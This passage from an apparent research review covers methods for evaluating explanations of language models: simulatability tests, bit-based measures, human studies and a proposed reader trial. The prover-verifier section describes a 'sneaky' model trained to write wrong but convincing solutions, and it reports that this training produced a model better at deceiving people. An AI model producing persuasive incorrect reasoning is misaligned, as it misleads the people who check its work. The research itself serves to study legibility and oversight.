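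Adding explanations raised scores only slightly for three of the four language models, and the fourth did not follow this pattern. The quality of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. One method explained the category "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The average score on a set of medical professions was 71.2% with either method's explanations.

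Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" stops the language models from solving the task directly, but an explanation that only revealed which label meant "surgeon" then scored higher than every real explanation method. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation like this as a check, and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

### Measuring the help in bits

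Simulatability can also be measured with description length, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025). This study concerns explanations that score each input word by its influence on the answer. It is one of six studies in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

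In one example, a language model is asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model has memorized the answer, Newport, but a passage in the prompt gives the location as Ankara. A small classifier uses the five highest influence scores from the passage to predict whether the model answered from the passage or from memory.

The classifier starts untrained and learns from each case after predicting it. If it gives the right source probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in the first four cases, those cases take 1, 0.74, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, an average of 0.55. The average is lower for explanations the classifier can learn to use quickly. Like the newer forms of MDL that replace the two-part code, this measure counts no bits for the explanation itself.

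When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, the best method typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. Two widely used methods removed about 9%. When two passages conflicted, a new method called MechLight removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used.

No people took part in this measurement. The classifier sees only the highlighted words' scores, not the words themselves, so its success is little evidence that a person could use the highlights. Sun and colleagues leave studies with people to future work. Another study in the thesis, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), also replaced people with a network that had the same architecture as the model being explained.

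People took part in three of the six studies. In two of them, they rated explanations written in ordinary language and generally preferred those from the thesis's methods to those from simpler ones. One of these two studies compared two versions of a method for explaining why a model was uncertain. People rated the version more faithful to the model's uncertainty as less helpful, so a trainer who relied on ratings alone would have picked the less faithful one.

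### What people gained

The third study with people measured their decisions as well as their opinions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight factual claims with an AI system's help. For each claim, participants saw the system's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents containing the evidence. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the system's uncertainty. A control group instead read a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

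| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |

People found both types of explanation more helpful than the restatement, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts. In every group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, a gap that shows how well they told the two apart. The explanations also didn't affect people's confidence or their trust in the system.

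The explanations may have saved some reading. People in the control group opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% in the other groups. Access to the evidence could also have hidden a benefit, because anyone with a poor explanation could consult the documents instead. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. It still shows that asking people to rate helpfulness can't replace measuring what they do.

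### Signs of confusion in real conversations

Experiments like this one use a few selected texts. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that ChatGPT and Gemini users had agreed to share. They counted conversations in which people repeated or rephrased an earlier request, or told the system they didn't understand its reply. They compared these events with the properties of the preceding replies.

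Longer replies were not consistently harder to follow. In both subjects, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when replies were short, but this advantage shrank as replies got longer. In the financial conversations, longer replies went with fewer requests for clarification when density (the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words) was low, and with more when it was high. The health conversations didn't clearly show this second pattern.

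The finding about density matters for length penalties because deleting words such as "that" and "the" makes text both shorter and denser. In the financial conversations, the odds that people asked for clarification also varied with their purpose. The odds were about 2.6 times as high when people were trying to learn about a subject, and about a quarter lower when they were looking up a simple fact.

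These are associations, and a difficult subject could cause both dense writing and confusion. The method also misses readers who give up, or who misunderstand a reply without realising it. An experiment by Friedman and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, tested for such unnoticed misunderstandings by giving people explanations of different lengths. When the AI's reasoning was wrong, people spotted the error most accurately with medium-length explanations.

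### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Catching errors was also the aim of an early attempt to make reasoning legible through training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. The method has two steps, which repeat over several rounds:

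1. The smaller model, the *verifier*, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model, the *prover*, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.

The sneaky solutions make the verifier harder to fool in the next round, so the helpful prover can't rely on superficial persuasion.

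The researchers then asked people to judge, within a time limit, whether solutions were correct. People found the solutions difficult to judge when the prover was trained only for correct answers. As the game went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The verifier was therefore a fairly good stand-in for human readers, including their weaknesses, and the same training produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

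Training for legibility also made the prover less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the version trained only for correct answers.

Kim and Lee try to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator, which has to keep the solver's answer, then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. Their version of the original method was right only 22.3% of the time, though they suggest it might have done better if the model could have reasoned before writing its proof.

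The translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised during training, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, a much weaker condition than stating what produced the answer. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could check a solution, which is possible even if the solution doesn't describe how the model found it.

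### A trial of the central claim

The central claim is that a description-length reward produces reasoning that lets people understand the model. Testing this requires comparing the reward with simpler alternatives, using readers who played no part in the training. A suitable trial would have four arms.

| Arm | Reasoning that readers see |
|---|---|
| No penalty | From a model rewarded only for correct answers |
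| Length penalty | From a model that also loses a fixed amount for each token |
| Description-length reward | From a model rewarded for how much its reasoning helps a decoder, minus λ for each bit of surprisal under a frozen model |
| Plain rewriting | From the no-penalty model, rewritten in plain language by another model |

All training runs would start from the same model. The experimenters would choose the two penalties so that the chains were about equally long, as Massoli and colleagues did. Otherwise, one arm might do better only because its chains were shorter or longer. Each arm would also need several training runs, because in Clark and colleagues' experiment on grammar, runs that differed only in their random seed could end with opposite habits.

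Readers would not know which arm their texts came from. They would see a question, the model's answer and its reasoning, and then predict the model's answer to a changed question, such as the parcel question with a weight of 1.5 kg. The experimenters would determine the correct prediction by running the model on the changed question several times. The change should alter the model's answer in half of the cases, so that always predicting the same answer as before scores 50%. The model should be wrong in many of the cases, so that readers can't succeed just by solving the problem themselves.

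The trial would record three things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct predictions.
- **Time** matters because a short text that takes ten minutes to decipher has saved the reader nothing.
- **Confidence** shows whether the reasoning persuades people more than it informs them.

If readers give their confidence as a probability, the experimenters can also score them in bits, exactly as the reward scores the AI decoder. If the reasoning improves the decoder's score by a full bit per question but people's scores by only a tenth of a bit, the model has learned to write mainly for the decoder.

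The number of readers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To tell an accuracy of p1 from an accuracy of p2, each arm needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p2 − p1)²

independent judgements, where p is the average of p1 and p2. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 60% and 70%, n is 356.

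Judgements by the same person are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. If each reader judges m items and the correlation between one reader's judgements is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 items each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 680 judgements from 68 readers. Comparing the description-length arm with each of the other three takes three tests, and any of them could give a false positive by chance. Dividing the 5% risk among them raises the requirement to 91 readers per arm, or 364 in total. The study also needs many questions, because thousands of judgements about five questions would reveal little about any others.

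The models may also differ in how consistent their answers are, as they did in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments. Some readers should therefore make predictions without seeing the reasoning, so that the trial can compare how much the reasoning improves accuracy in each arm. If people are right half the time without the reasoning, detecting a 10-point difference between the two arms' improvements takes about 750 independent judgements with the reasoning and another 750 without it in each arm, or about 3,000 in total.

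Comparing the description-length reward with the length penalty would show whether the reward does more than make text shorter. Plain rewriting is harder to beat. Kim and Lee's results suggest that a separate model can rewrite a solution without changing its answer. If readers predict just as well from rewritten text, a trainer could leave the original reasoning unpenalised. But rewriting may turn a muddled chain of thought into a tidy argument that the model never followed. Readers would then become more confident without predicting any better, so the trial has to record both their confidence and their accuracy.
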